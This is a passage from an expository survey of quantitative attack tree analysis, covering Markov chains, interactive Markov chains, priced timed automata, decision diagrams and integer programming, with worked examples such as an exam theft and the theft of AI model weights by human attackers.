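| Day 20 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
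| Day 30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Mean | 30 days | 15 days | 14 days |

Adding the exploit makes a large difference to an attacker who has only the credentials. An attacker who already has the exploit saves just a day on average by adding the credentials, because most of the time then goes to getting the foothold, which neither route into the weights speeds up.

For bigger chains, Arnold and colleagues calculate F(t) by uniformization. This gives every state the same jump rate, at least as high as the highest real one, and the extra jumps return to the state they started from. In the example, the common rate can be 0.25 per day. At each jump, an attacker who is outside then gets a foothold with probability 0.4 and stays outside with probability 0.6. An attacker with a foothold always gets access at the next jump. After n ≥ 1 jumps, the attacker has access with probability 1 − 0.6^(n−1). The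 number of jumps in 14 days has a Poisson distribution with mean 3.5, and averaging over it gives 0.61 again. The calculation needs only multiplication and addition, and it can stop once the remaining numbers of jumps are too unlikely to matter.

### A chain for each gate

Suppose one child of a gate has a chain with m unfinished states, starting probabilities α and matrix A, and the other has a chain with n unfinished states, starting probabilities β and matrix B. The columns a and b list the rates at which the first and second chains jump to their final states. If neither chain can start in its final state, a standard theorem gives the chain for the gate.

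| Gate | Start | Matrix, row by row | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEQ | (α, 0) | (A, aβ); (0, B) | m + n |
| OR | α ⊗ β | A ⊕ B | mn |
| AND | (α ⊗ β, 0, 0) | (A ⊕ B, I ⊗ b, a ⊗ I); (0, A, 0); (0, 0, B) | mn + m + n |

When two attack steps run in parallel, the combined chain needs one state for every pair of their states, to record how far each step has progressed. The Kronecker product (⊗) and Kronecker sum (⊕) combine the matrices of the two chains into matrices over these pairs. In A ⊕ B, either step can change state at its own rate.

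The SEQ construction joins the chains end to end by sending every jump that would have finished the first chain to the start of the second. The OR construction runs both chains together and finishes when either one succeeds. The AND construction also runs both together, but it continues with the remaining chain after one finishes, so it needs m + n extra states.

The number of leaves in an attack tree is a poor guide to the size of its Markov chain, because chain sizes multiply under AND and OR gates but add under SEQ gates. Arnold and colleagues modelled a student stealing an exam with a tree of 12 leaves, which have 32 unfinished states in total. Their tree for Stuxnet, the malicious program that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, has 14 leaves with 41 unfinished states. The exam tree still produces a much larger chain, with 15,121 states compared with 94, because the student has many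 alternative routes, while the Stuxnet attack went through most of its stages one after another.

### Making the chains smaller

Different chains can have the same distribution of attack times, so an analyst may replace a large chain with a small one. Suppose an attacker has to complete two steps in parallel, each taking 20 days on average. The AND construction gives three states: both steps under way, only the first left, and only the second left. Once one step is done, the other takes 20 more days on average whichever it is, so the last two states can merge. The attacker then leaves the first of the two remaining states at a rate of 0.1 per day and the second at 0.05 per day. This is the same chain as for a foothold followed by stolen credentials. With thirty equal steps in parallel, merging reduces about a billion states to thirty.

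Arnold and colleagues used an algorithm by Pulungan and Hermanns, both members of the group, that can also remove states no such merging would find. It works on the Laplace–Stieltjes transform of the distribution, which is the average value of e^(−sX) as a function of s. For a phase-type distribution, this is a ratio of two polynomials. In a chain without loops, each state contributes a factor (s + its exit rate) to the denominator. If the numerator also has that factor, the two cancel and the state is superfluous. In the example of two 20-day steps, the three-state chain has the denominator (s + 0.1)(s + 0.05)² and a factor (s + 0.05) in the numerator, so one state can be removed.

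The algorithm first rearranges the chain into a single line of states, ordered by exit rate, that the attacker may enter at any point. It then tests the states one at a time and removes those it doesn't need, until it can remove no more. Because the computation grows with the cube of the number of states, it is best to compress after every gate, before the next AND or OR gate multiplies the sizes of the chains it combines. APHzip, the tool that does this, cut the chain for the stolen exam from 15,121 states to 160, and the entire analysis took about nine seconds.

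Compression can't always shrink the chain. Three parallel steps that take 10, 20 and 40 days on average need all seven states, because the formula for their maximum contains seven different exponentials. According to an abstract in APHzip's *Publications*, a similar result was proved in 2008 for Erlang distributions, each of which is the sum of several equal exponential stages. Even the smallest possible chain for the maximum of several Erlang distributions grows exponentially with their number.

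### The bank robbery again

In the bank robbery from the first section, the break-in has rate 1, the key rate 2, the combination rate 1 and the escape rate 5, while cutting the safe open takes two stages of rate 3 each. The key and combination together need 3 states, and the safe needs 3 × 2 = 6. The SEQ gate adds the state counts of its steps, so the whole robbery has 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 states.

As the first section noted, Arnold and colleagues print the AND-gate figure of 0.57 for the ordered robbery too. A simple check shows that this is too high. Leave out the safe altogether, so that the robber only has to break in and escape. The probability that these two steps together take less than one unit is

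1 − (5e^(−1) − e^(−5))/4 = 0.54

Opening the safe can only make the robbery longer, so the true figure must be below 0.54.

To get it, one needs the probability that the robber is still working on the safe after y units, which is

S(y) = (1 − (1 − e^(−2y))(1 − e^(−y))) × (1 + 3y) e^(−3y)

The first factor is the chance that he still lacks the key or the combination, and the rest is the chance that he hasn't finished cutting. Combining S(y) with the times for the break-in and the escape gives 0.275. Opening the safe takes about half a unit on average and the whole robbery takes 1.7 units, so one would expect a probability well under one half.

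### Where timed and untimed analysis agree

The gate formulas also explain the theorem in the first section, that timed and untimed analysis agree for a tree without SEQ gates. The distribution function of the maximum of the children's times is the product of their distribution functions, which is the untimed rule for an AND gate. The distribution function of the minimum likewise matches the untimed rule for an OR gate.

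A tree with only AND and OR gates doesn't need a Markov chain. The chains are useful under a SEQ gate, where the probability of finishing by a given day depends on the full time distributions of both steps. Suppose that each of two steps has a 50% chance of finishing by day 10. If the quick cases take one day, the two steps in sequence finish by day 10 with probability 0.25, but if the quick cases take nine days, the probability is zero.

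The theorem gives a shortcut for large trees. Arnold and colleagues studied a home-payment system, then under development, that lets elderly or disabled people order and pay for goods through a box attached to the television. The attacker is a carer who wants to use the box to enrich himself, for instance by stealing the payment card and getting the password. The tree has 92 leaves and 56 gates and is up to 14 levels deep. Its full Markov chain would have had about 10¹⁰ states, which they estimated would take several weeks to compress and analyse.

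Instead, they cut the tree into nine subtrees joined by OR gates. They calculated each subtree's distribution function at a list of times, then combined the nine results at each time with the untimed OR rule. The nine chains had 647 states in total before compression and 482 after it, and the analysis took about 552 seconds. Most of the reduction came from cutting the tree, since compression removed only about a quarter of the remaining states. This method works only if no step appears in more than one subtree. A tree with a SEQ gate at its root, like the bank robbery, can't be split this way, although its individual stages may be.

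### What the school should do

The exam example also shows how a defender can use the result to choose a countermeasure. The student can break into the office or steal its key, hack the mail server or the file repository, or bribe or otherwise approach the lecturer. The school can afford to counter only one of these threats. It could buy password-protected safe boxes, which would make stealing the key useless, or forbid staff to send exams by email, which would close off the mailbox. To compare the options, Arnold and colleagues deleted the part of the tree that each would block and recalculated the distribution.

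The school is open for 12 hours, so the relevant value is F(12), the probability of a successful theft within that time. Forbidding email, the cheaper measure, cut this probability by a third, which was more than the safe boxes did. The analyst could read this off two curves in a few seconds.

The researchers made up the durations for this example, and their calculation assumes that the email ban works perfectly, which may be unrealistic in a school. The OR gates also assume that the student pursues every route at once. If he had to choose one, closing off the mailbox would protect the exam only if he would have chosen the mailbox. Arnold and colleagues concede that realistic data on the timing of attacks are hard to get, and recommend the method mainly for "what if" questions like this one. The method seems suitable for comparing two countermeasures, because errors that affect both curves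 in the same way may not change the answer. It is much less suitable for estimating a single probability from one curve.

### A copy that takes exactly ten days

The table for the stolen weights stops when the attacker has access, but he still has to copy the file, which takes exactly ten days. No finite Markov chain has a fixed duration, so the usual approximation is an Erlang distribution with k stages in sequence, each with a rate of k/10 per day. The mean is ten days for any k, and the standard deviation is 10/√k, the smallest possible for a chain with k unfinished states and that mean.

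The table shows the result when copying follows the attacker who tries both routes. The true chance of finishing by day 10 is zero.

| Stages used for copying | States in the whole chain | Standard deviation of copying time | Calculated chance of finishing by day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 days | 15% |
| 10 | 12 | 3.2 days | 3.4% |
| 100 | 102 | 1 day | 0.5% |

With a single exponential stage, the model assigns a 15% probability to an impossible outcome. A hundred stages are good enough for most purposes, and the chain still has only 102 states because copying is the last step in a SEQ gate, where state counts add. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of a day would require 10,000 stages.

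The number of states grows steeply when fixed delays run in parallel. If the thief had to copy three files of different sizes at once, each modelled with a hundred stages, the AND construction would give about a million states, and the 2008 proof suggests that compression might not reduce that number enough to help. In the simple example, it is better to calculate the probability exactly. Copying always takes ten days, so the probability that the weights have been stolen by day 24 is the probability that the thief has access by day 14, which is 0.61. This shortcut does not work for a tree with fixed delays in many places, and a method that measures time with clocks suits such a tree better than a chain.

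### Steps that several branches share

The gate formulas require independent children. Arnold and colleagues' definition of an attack tree lets one step feed several gates, but their formulas and proof fail for such a tree. The first section gave an example with costs, in which one forged badge opened both a turnstile and a door. When applied to attack time, the formulas can give either an overestimate or an underestimate.

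Suppose an analyst draws the theft of the weights as an OR gate over two complete attacks, "foothold, then credentials" and "foothold, then exploit". The drawing is correct, but the gate-by-gate calculation treats the shared foothold as two separate attempts and uses whichever succeeds first. As a result, the calculated mean time to access falls from 14 days to 12, and F(14) rises from 0.61 to 0.68.

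Under an AND gate, counting a shared step twice makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose a thief needs both the weights and the software that runs them, and one administrator's password, which takes 10 days on average to steal, gives access to both. The probability that he has both by day 10 is 0.63. A calculation that counts the password twice gives a probability of 0.63² = 0.40 and a mean time of 15 days.

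The analyst can sometimes repair the tree by moving the shared step, as in the original drawing, where one foothold comes before both routes. But steps often overlap in ways that no rearrangement can remove. *Truth or Dare* (2018), a doctoral thesis, calls the assumption of non-shared nodes "strong and unrealistic". Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022) sorted attack trees into classes by whether branches share steps and whether the order of steps matters, because these features break the simple upward calculation.

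### Interactive Markov chains

Fault tree analysts had encountered shared components earlier, because two machines often depend on the same power supply or spare part. *DFTCalc*, by Arnold, Belinfante and colleagues, described a tool that models every leaf and gate of a fault tree as an input/output interactive Markov chain, a separate component that sends and receives signals. Some of its transitions take a random, exponentially distributed time, as in an ordinary Markov chain. The others happen instantly, when the component sends or receives a signal.

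In the theft of the weights, the foothold is one component, which sends the signal "foothold" after an exponentially distributed delay with rate 0.1. The components for the credentials and the exploit are idle until they receive this signal, then start their own random delays. The OR gate passes on a success signal from either. Both routes depend on the same foothold, even if the analyst has drawn it more than once, so the mean is 14 days, not 12.

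To analyse the tree, the tool combines two components into one whose states are pairs of their states. If neither component has to wait for the other, either may move. Exponential delays are memoryless, so the combined component need not record how long the slower one has been waiting. The tool then hides the signals that no remaining component receives, merges the states that behave alike, and adds the next component. It repeats this until one chain is left. The order in which it combines components greatly affects the size of the intermediate chains, and the tool chooses this order by a rule of thumb.

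One DFTCalc test case is a heart pump in which two pumps share one spare. Its ten basic components can be working or broken in more than a thousand combinations, but the final chain has 16 states. DFTCalc calculates a 0.046 probability of failure within 10,000 hours. When nothing determines the order in which signals arrive, the model contains nondeterminism, a choice without a probability, and the tool reports the lowest and highest possible results.

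In *Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (2015), Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga extended the tool to attack trees under the name ATCalc. When the attack begins, the root sends an activation signal down through the gates. Each leaf starts its delay when the signal reaches it, and success signals travel back up. They also added components for the defender, who detects an attack step after a random delay and acts against it after another.

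The way Kumar and colleagues calculate rates can overstate an attacker's chance of success. If a step succeeds with probability p within time t, they set its rate to −ln(1 − p)/t. A step with a 25% chance of success in 10 hours gets a rate of 0.029 per hour, or a mean of about 35 hours. This is fine if 25% is the chance of success within ten hours of work. But they start from the probability that the step ever succeeds, so the formula makes a step that usually fails certain to succeed eventually. After 100 hours, its probability of success is 94%. They acknowledge that in their model an attacker with enough time always succeeds. The fixed-probability leaf in a BDMP avoids the problem, because an attacker who fails that step never succeeds at it later.

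The 2015 model by Kumar and colleagues had no gate for steps in a fixed order and didn't yet cover attack steps shared between branches. Both features matter for the examples here. Kumar and colleagues left them to later work, although the signals offer a natural way to add them. *Truth or Dare* added sequential AND and OR gates, but by then it relied mainly on timed automata.

None of these chains includes costs. ATCalc gives the probability that an attack succeeds by any chosen time, and APHzip gives the whole curve of that probability over time, but neither shows that starting both routes to the weights costs $300,000, while the exploit route alone costs $270,000 and takes only one day longer on average. In 2014 Arnold and colleagues listed the costs of attack steps among the things they still had to add.

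## The cheapest attack before a deadline, 2015–2023

A year later, Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga (2015) added costs with a different kind of model in *Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis via Priced Timed Automata*. Their automata have clocks instead of jump rates, so a ten-day delay lasts exactly ten days, and they keep a running total of what the attacker has spent. But they contain no probabilities. Each step takes a known time, or a time within a known range, and the analyst looks for the least an attacker can spend to reach the goal by a given day.

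### Clocks, guards and invariants

A timed automaton is a state machine with clocks. It is always in one of a finite number of locations, such as "copying" or "finished", and moves between them along transitions. All its clocks run at the same speed, and a transition can reset a clock to zero. The machine can take a transition only while the clocks satisfy the transition's condition, called a guard, and it must leave a location before the clocks violate the location's condition, called an invariant.

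Copying the model weights takes exactly ten days, so modeling it requires both an invariant and a guard. When copying starts, the automaton resets a clock x. The "copying" location has the invariant x ≤ 10, which prevents the attacker from taking longer than ten days, and the transition to "finished" has the guard x ≥ 10, which prevents him from finishing earlier. The Markov chain in the previous section needed a hundred stages to approximate this delay and still gave a small chance of finishing too soon.

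If the guard is x ≥ 10 and the invariant is x ≤ 30, the step can take any time from 10 to 30 days. The duration is nondeterministic, so an analyst can only find the best or worst case.

Several automata can run side by side as a network and synchronise by signals, as the components in DFTCalc do. Arcile and André (2022), in *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security*, found very roughly a hundred works that apply timed automata to security. These works most often use the model checker UPPAAL, which supports such networks and searches them exhaustively.

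### What prices add

A priced timed automaton also adds up costs. A transition can add a fixed sum, such as the $250,000 for the exploit, and a location can add a sum for each day the automaton spends there, such as wages or server rent.

Daily costs can change which attack is cheapest. With fixed durations, the credentials route in the running example costs $50,000 over 40 days and the exploit route $270,000 over 25. If the attacker also pays a team $2,000 a day, the totals rise to $130,000 and $320,000, so the credentials route is still cheaper. Before team pay, the exploit route costs $220,000 more but takes 15 fewer days, so it becomes cheaper once the team costs more than about $14,700 a day. A large organisation that employs expensive specialists may therefore choose the faster attack even without a deadline.

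### From a tree to a network of automata

The translation gives every leaf and gate its own automaton. In *Effective Analysis of Attack Trees* (Kumar, Schivo and colleagues, 2018), the leaf has three locations, here called "waiting", "active" and "completed". An activation signal moves the leaf from "waiting" to "active". A guard and an invariant keep it there for the duration of the step, and it sends a completion signal as it leaves. If the model includes prices, the leaf also adds the cost of the step to the total when the attacker begins it.

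The gates pass these signals up and down the tree, much as in ATCalc. An AND gate activates all its children at once, and a SEQ gate activates each child when the previous one finishes. To find the cheapest attack, the model must also let the attacker start only one child of an OR gate, because otherwise he would pay for every route.

The theft of the weights starts on day 0, when the root activates the foothold, which adds $20,000 to the cost and completes on day 10. The root then activates the OR gate, where the attacker chooses between the credentials and the exploit. When the chosen leaf completes, the OR gate signals the root, which activates the copying.

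The network counts the cost of a step only once, even if several branches share it. One automaton models the forged badge from the first section, which opens both a turnstile and a door. This automaton adds $100 once and sends its completion signal to both gates, so the network gives the correct minimum of $100.

Wolters (2016), in *Analysis of Attack Trees with Timed Automata*, wrote a program that turns a tree drawn in ADTool, a widely used attack tree editor, into an UPPAAL model, so an analyst doesn't have to draw the automata by hand. The program has ready-made automata for AND and OR gates and for leaves whose durations lie in a range, are exponentially distributed, or consist of several exponential stages. The exponential versions are for simulation, because a search for the cheapest run doesn't use probabilities.

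### Searching for the cheapest run

In UPPAAL, the query for a possible attack is

`E<> toplevel.completed`

Here E means "there is some run of the network" and <> means "at some point in it", so the query asks whether the attacker can ever complete the root. UPPAAL answers yes or no and, if the answer is yes, gives a run as evidence. UPPAAL CORA, a version for cost-optimal analysis, looks for the run with the lowest cost. To impose a deadline of 30 days, the analyst adds a clock t that never resets and asks

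`E<> toplevel.completed && t <= 30`

A clock can take infinitely many values, so the search can't try each one separately. Suppose the attacker has a foothold and could start the exploit on day 10, 10.5 or 11.3. These runs pass through the same locations in the same order, so CORA groups them into one set of clock values with upper and lower limits. A finite number of these sets covers every run, and CORA stores the lowest cost of reaching each set.

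Suppose the search always continues the cheapest unfinished run. It begins with the foothold, for $20,000, and can then continue with the credentials, for a total of $50,000, or with the exploit, for a total of $270,000. It takes the credentials first, adds the copying, and reaches the root on day 40. A run's total cost never goes down, so the exploit run cannot end below $270,000, and the search can stop with $50,000 as the answer.

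With a 30-day deadline, the credentials run reaches the access stage on day 30 with ten days of copying still to do, so the search abandons it. It returns to the exploit run, which completes the root on day 25, so the cheapest attack that meets the deadline costs $270,000. An analyst can also limit both time and cost. In this example, no attack finishes within 30 days for less than $100,000.

Kumar, Ruijters and Stoelinga tried the method on several standard examples from the literature and reported that its results agreed with earlier analyses. This is evidence that the translation is correct, but not that the costs and durations on the leaves are accurate. The examples were also small. Two that later researchers reused have 12 and 20 nodes, counting both gates and leaves.

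### The cost-time front

Repeating the search with different deadlines gives the cheapest attack for each one.

| Deadline | Cheapest attack that meets it | Minimum cost |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 25 days | None | Impossible at any price |
| 25 days to just under 40 | Foothold, exploit, copying | $270,000 |
| 40 days or more | Foothold, credentials, copying | $50,000 |

The minimum cost drops from $270,000 to $50,000 when the deadline reaches 40 days. The 25-day attack for $270,000 and the 40-day attack for $50,000 form the cost-time front, also called the Pareto front. An attack is on this front if no other attack is at least as good in both cost and time and better in one. Starting both routes at once isn't on the front, because it also takes 25 days but costs $300,000.

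An analyst can find the front by searching for the cheapest attack without a deadline, then repeating the search with a deadline slightly shorter than the time the last attack took, until no attack meets the deadline. If two attacks cost the same, the search may return the slower one, so the analyst should also search for the fastest attack at each cost.

A defender can use the front to choose a countermeasure. Suppose the weights lose their value to a thief after 30 days, because a better model comes out. Training staff to protect their passwords might double the cost of stealing credentials, but the minimum cost of an attack that finishes in time would stay at $270,000. Repairing the flaw behind the exploit would leave no attack that finishes in time, so it is the better choice. If the weights keep their value for years, training is the better choice, because doubling the cost of stealing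 credentials raises the minimum from $50,000 to $80,000, while repairing the flaw leaves it at $50,000.

Skill also affects the front. An attacker who can neither write nor buy the exploit has only the 40-day attack, so he cannot meet a 30-day deadline whatever his budget.

These results depend on exact durations. If stealing credentials can take anywhere from 10 to 30 days, the mean is still 20, but the search can use the shortest duration. The $50,000 attack then takes 30 days and meets the deadline. That makes $50,000 the lowest possible cost for a lucky attacker. It is a cautious figure for a defender, but it may describe very few real attempts.

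### An attacker who picks a route

The attacker in the previous section's Markov chain starts both routes as soon as he has a foothold, so he would have to pay for both. With fixed durations he would waste $30,000, because the exploit always works 15 days before the credentials could. The second route is a useful backup when durations are random, since the exploit sometimes takes much longer than five days.

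The table compares the two kinds of model for a 30-day deadline. The last column comes from the distributions in the previous section, where an attacker who has access by day 20 finishes copying by day 30.

| Routes tried | Cost | Finishing day with fixed durations | Chance of finishing by day 30 with random durations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials only | $50,000 | 40 | 0.40 |
| Exploit only | $270,000 | 25 | 0.75 |
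| Both at once | $300,000 | 25 | 0.78 |

The last $30,000 raises the attacker's chance of success by three percentage points. More importantly, the fixed durations rule out the $50,000 attack and make the $270,000 attack look certain. If the durations were exponential, the $50,000 attack would succeed two times in five, and the $270,000 attack would miss the deadline a quarter of the time. A defender who reads "minimum cost $270,000" as "nobody with less money can do this in 30 days" is ignoring the chance that a cheaper attack finishes early. Models that combine costs with random durations need simulation, which the next section covers.

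### A step that hides the choice of route

Answering different questions about an attack tree often requires different programs, each with its own file format. Kumar, Schivo and colleagues wrote ATTop, a tool that translates attack trees between these formats and into UPPAAL models. It also translates UPPAAL's output back into steps of the tree, so an analyst doesn't have to find the attack in several pages of locations and clocks.

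The test of ATTop used an attack tree for breaking into an internet-connected household device. The attacker needs login credentials and a connection to the home network, and can work on both at once. He can connect by cable or Wi-Fi. He then exploits a flaw in the device and runs a malicious script.

| Step | Cost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Get credentials | $100 | 10 hours |
| Cable: find a network port | $10 | 1 hour |
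| Cable: imitate a trusted device's address | $50 | 30 minutes |
| Wi-Fi: find the network | $10 | 5 hours |
| Wi-Fi: break its keys | $100 | 2 hours |
| Exploit the flaw in the device | $10 | 1 hour |
| Run the script | $100 | 30 minutes |

ATTop converted the tree for ADTool, which calculated a minimum cost of $270, and then used UPPAAL to find the shortest time, 690 minutes. Translating and analysing the tree with UPPAAL took 6.5 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer.

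The two numbers come from separate calculations, and UPPAAL's fastest attack is not ADTool's cheapest one. UPPAAL's attack uses Wi-Fi and costs $320, although Kumar and colleagues label it the cheapest in their drawing of the tree. The cable route costs $270 and also takes 690 minutes, because getting the credentials takes ten hours and either connection is ready long before that. A search for the shortest time can therefore return either route, but a search for the cheapest attack within 690 minutes would return the cable route. Since that route is both the cheapest and as fast as any other, the front for this tree has only one corner.

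A defender should look for the steps that determine the total time. If getting the credentials took an hour longer, so would this attack, but making the Wi-Fi keys four times as hard to break would not delay it. If the attacker already had the credentials, the connection would matter, and he would need 2.5 hours by cable or 6.5 hours over Wi-Fi.

In the fastest run, the attacker breaks the Wi-Fi keys in the first two hours, three hours before he has found the network, because the tree doesn't specify the order of these two steps. The omission is harmless here, since doing them in sequence would take seven hours, still less than ten. But an exhaustive search will use any shortcut that a tree leaves open, so an analyst should read through the attack it finds and not just take the number.

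### State explosion

Each leaf automaton can be waiting, active or completed. A tree with 7 leaves, like the household device, has at most 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations, but one with 20 leaves has up to 3.5 billion. SEQ gates rule out many of these, since a later stage can't be active while an earlier one is waiting, but steps that can run in parallel remain a problem. This growth is called state explosion, and it limits every method that searches all the combinations.

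Clocks enlarge the state space further. Unlike a Markov chain, a timed automaton has to record how long each parallel step has been running, so the analysis may have to store many sets of clock values for a single combination of locations.

Kumar and colleagues describe the resulting choice between two versions of UPPAAL. CORA gives exact answers but becomes impractical on larger trees. The simulation version is faster and can handle larger trees, but it gives only estimates and can't produce the run that corresponds to an answer.

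### How hard the problem is

An attack tree has no loops, and each step happens at most once, so it is much simpler than the networks UPPAAL can analyse in general. In *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*, Budde and Stoelinga (2021) objected that model checkers make little use of this simplicity, and looked for algorithms designed for trees.

They also proved that finding the successful attack with the fewest steps is NP-hard when branches can share steps, even if the tree has only AND and OR gates. Their proof starts from satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of "true" and "false" for the variables in a logical formula makes the whole formula true.

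Turning the formula into a tree shows the connection. For each variable, the attacker has two possible steps, "make it true" and "make it false", joined by an OR gate. The formula is a list of conditions, each satisfied if any one of several variables has the right value, so each condition becomes an OR gate over the matching steps. An AND gate at the root joins all these OR gates. With n variables, every successful attack needs at least n steps, and an attack with exactly n steps exists only if the formula can be true. A fast method for finding the smallest attack would therefore also decide whether the formula can be true. So would a fast method for finding the cheapest attack, because if every step costs a dollar, the cheapest attack is also the smallest.

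The theorem is about the worst case, but the problem is easy for many trees. If no steps are shared, the upward pass gives the lowest cost or the shortest time. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) showed that the pass also works on trees with shared steps if counting a value twice has no effect. The shortest time in a tree with only AND and OR gates meets this condition, since the longer of 10 days and 10 days is still 10 days, but cost doesn't, because counting $100 twice gives $200.

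An upward pass can also compute a whole front. In the weights example, the access stage has the front {20 days for $30,000; 5 days for $250,000}. The SEQ gate adds the foothold's 10 days and $20,000 to both pairs and then the 10 days of copying, which gives {40 days for $50,000; 25 days for $270,000}. At each gate, the calculation discards any pair that is worse than another in time or cost and no better in the other. Budde and Stoelinga had listed fronts for trees with SEQ gates as an open problem in 2021, and the 2022 paper included a method for trees without shared steps. The running example is therefore simple enough to solve without an automaton.

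The calculation has to carry cost and time together as pairs. Separate passes would give $50,000 and 25 days, which are each correct, but no single attack achieves both.

### Decision diagrams for shared steps

For trees that share steps but have no SEQ gates, Budde and Stoelinga use a binary decision diagram. The diagram is a sequence of yes-or-no questions about whether the attacker carries out each step, and it ends in success or failure. It leaves out questions that no longer affect the result.

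The diagram first branches on whether the intruder gets the forged badge. If he does, he succeeds for $100. If not, he succeeds only if he both distracts the guard for $30 and follows an employee in for $80, a total of $110. The cheapest successful attack therefore costs $100. Two gates in the tree need the badge, but it appears only once in the diagram, so its cost is counted only once.

The second-cheapest path is the second-cheapest attack, and so on, so an analyst can list, say, the ten cheapest attacks with a standard shortest-path algorithm. This helps a defender more than a single answer, because blocking the cheapest attack achieves little if the next one costs only $10 more.

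The calculation visits each question in the diagram once, so it is fast if the diagram is small. Diagrams for trees like these are often compact in practice, but for some trees they can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The difficulty that the theorem describes then lies in building the diagram. The diagrams also do not record the order of steps, so they can't be used to find the shortest time in a tree with SEQ gates.

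### Integer programming for the shortest time

*Attack time analysis in dynamic attack trees via integer linear programming* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2021) gives a method for finding the shortest attack time when a tree has both shared steps and SEQ gates. The simple upward pass fails on such trees. Suppose steps a, b and c take 2, 3 and 4 days, and the attacker must finish a before starting b and finish b before starting c. The tree is an AND gate over two SEQ gates, which take 2 + 3 = 5 days and 3 + 4 = 7 days, so the upward pass returns 7. But the three steps must happen one after another, so the attack takes 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 days.

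Their method represents each node's finishing time as a variable and the tree as a set of inequalities. The finishing time of a leaf is at least its duration. An AND gate finishes no earlier than any of its children. Under a SEQ gate, the steps of one stage must end before those of the next begin. A standard solver then looks for the earliest finishing time of the root that satisfies all the inequalities.

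An OR gate needs an extra device, because it must wait for one child and may ignore the others. Let M be a number larger than any possible finishing time. In the weights example the four durations add up to 45 days, so M can be 46, which also stands for "never". The variables u and v are each 0 or 1, and the inequalities are

access ≥ credentials + 46(u − 1)

access ≥ exploit + 46(v − 1)

u + v ≥ 1

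If u = 0 and v = 1, the first inequality has no effect, because its right-hand side is zero or less. Under the second, access can't be gained before the exploit finishes on day 15. The solver assigns the unused credentials the value 46, and the root finishes on day 25. Choosing the credentials would give day 40 instead, so the solver chooses the exploit. If the root's value were 46, no attack would be possible.

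Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga needed large trees to test the method, but companies keep theirs confidential and published examples rarely have more than 25 nodes. They therefore combined published trees at random into 2,400 larger ones with 8 to 262 nodes. Half of these were harder because the trees combined to make them always shared a step. The table gives the results for this half.

| Method | Median time | Longest time | Unfinished after 10,000 seconds |
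|---|---|---|---|
| Listing the possible attacks (trees of up to 160 nodes) | 1.4 s | Over 10,000 s | 3.8% |
| The same, one module at a time | 3.2 s | Over 10,000 s | 3.1% |
| Integer programming | 1.3 s | 4.8 s | None |
| The same, one module at a time | 2.8 s | 9.5 s | None |

A module is a part of the tree that connects to the rest only through its top node, so an analyst can solve it separately and replace it with a single step. Splitting the tree into modules greatly helped methods that list attacks but slightly slowed integer programming, possibly because the solver already does something equivalent.

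Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga report speed-ups of up to a thousand times for larger trees, but going by the medians, the gain for a typical tree was small. The main advantage of integer programming is that it finished on every tree, while simple enumeration failed on 14% of the harder trees with 141 to 160 nodes, even with almost three hours for each. Nobody knows whether the artificial trees resemble the ones that companies use.

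The speed-up is also measured against listing attacks, not against automata. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga did not time UPPAAL because they consider its shortest time a different quantity, one that is only a lower bound because the automata can return an attack whose order of steps is impossible. In the example with a, b and c, the two SEQ gates start at the same time. If the second one starts b without waiting for a, the model finishes in 7 days instead of 9.

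Their own definition also has a drawback. It requires every step in one stage of a SEQ gate to end before any step in the next stage begins, so consecutive stages can't share a step. Suppose a thief uses the same foothold to steal the weights and then the software that runs them, and the analyst draws the foothold under both stages. The definition makes this attack impossible, because the foothold would have to end before it begins. They acknowledge that some people may not want this behaviour. An analyst who notices the problem can avoid it by making the foothold a separate first stage.

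### Where automata are still needed

Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues list which method suits which kind of tree. For the three quantities in this section, the choice is as follows.

| Quantity | No shared steps | Shared steps, no SEQ gates | Shared steps and SEQ gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | Upward pass | Decision diagram | Priced timed automata |
| Shortest time | Upward pass | Upward pass | Integer programming |
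| Cost-time front | Upward pass with fronts | Decision diagram with fronts | Priced timed automata |

The last column matters for real intrusions, where the order of steps is important and one stolen password often serves several purposes. To calculate cost alone, an analyst can usually treat each SEQ gate as an AND gate and use a decision diagram, since doing steps in order costs no more than doing them in parallel. This can underestimate the cost only if shared steps make the required order impossible. The cheapest attack before a deadline depends on both cost and order, so automata remain the established method.

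Integer programming could probably answer this question too. An analyst would add a variable for each step, equal to 1 if the attacker carries it out, and minimise the total cost while requiring the root to finish by day 30. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga mention such variables as another way to write their program, but they used the program only to find the shortest time.

Automata can also represent conditions that the tree cannot. The 690 minutes for the household device assume that the attacker can get the credentials and connect to the network at the same time, which may need two people. In UPPAAL, an analyst can add a variable that is "busy" while any step is active and prevents other steps from starting until it is free. A lone attacker then needs 13 hours by cable and 18.5 hours over Wi-Fi. Because the connection no longer overlaps with the ten-hour step, its duration adds to the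 total, and the fastest attack is the cable route, which is also the cheapest.

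## Simulated attackers and defenders, 2016–2026

An exhaustive search for the cheapest attack needs only the possible durations of each step. Calculating the probability of success also requires the likelihood of each duration, which makes it much harder. If three steps run in parallel and none has an exponential duration, the program must track how long each has been running, integrate over all three clocks at once, and repeat this for every order in which the steps might finish. Markov chains avoid this problem because exponential durations are memoryless, and priced timed automata avoid it because they contain no probabilities. Including defenders makes the calculation larger, since four optional safeguards give sixteen versions of the same system. From 2016, several research groups therefore gave up exact answers and simulated the attack many times instead.

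### Trees with defences

Kordy, Mauw and colleagues had already extended attack trees to include defences. In their attack-defence trees, a defensive measure can appear at any level, and the attacker can have steps that defeat it. If the company in the weights example asks for a code from the employee's phone at every login, stolen credentials are useless unless the attacker also persuades the employee to read out the code. The tree shows the code as a defence against the use of stolen credentials, and the persuasion as a counter to that defence.

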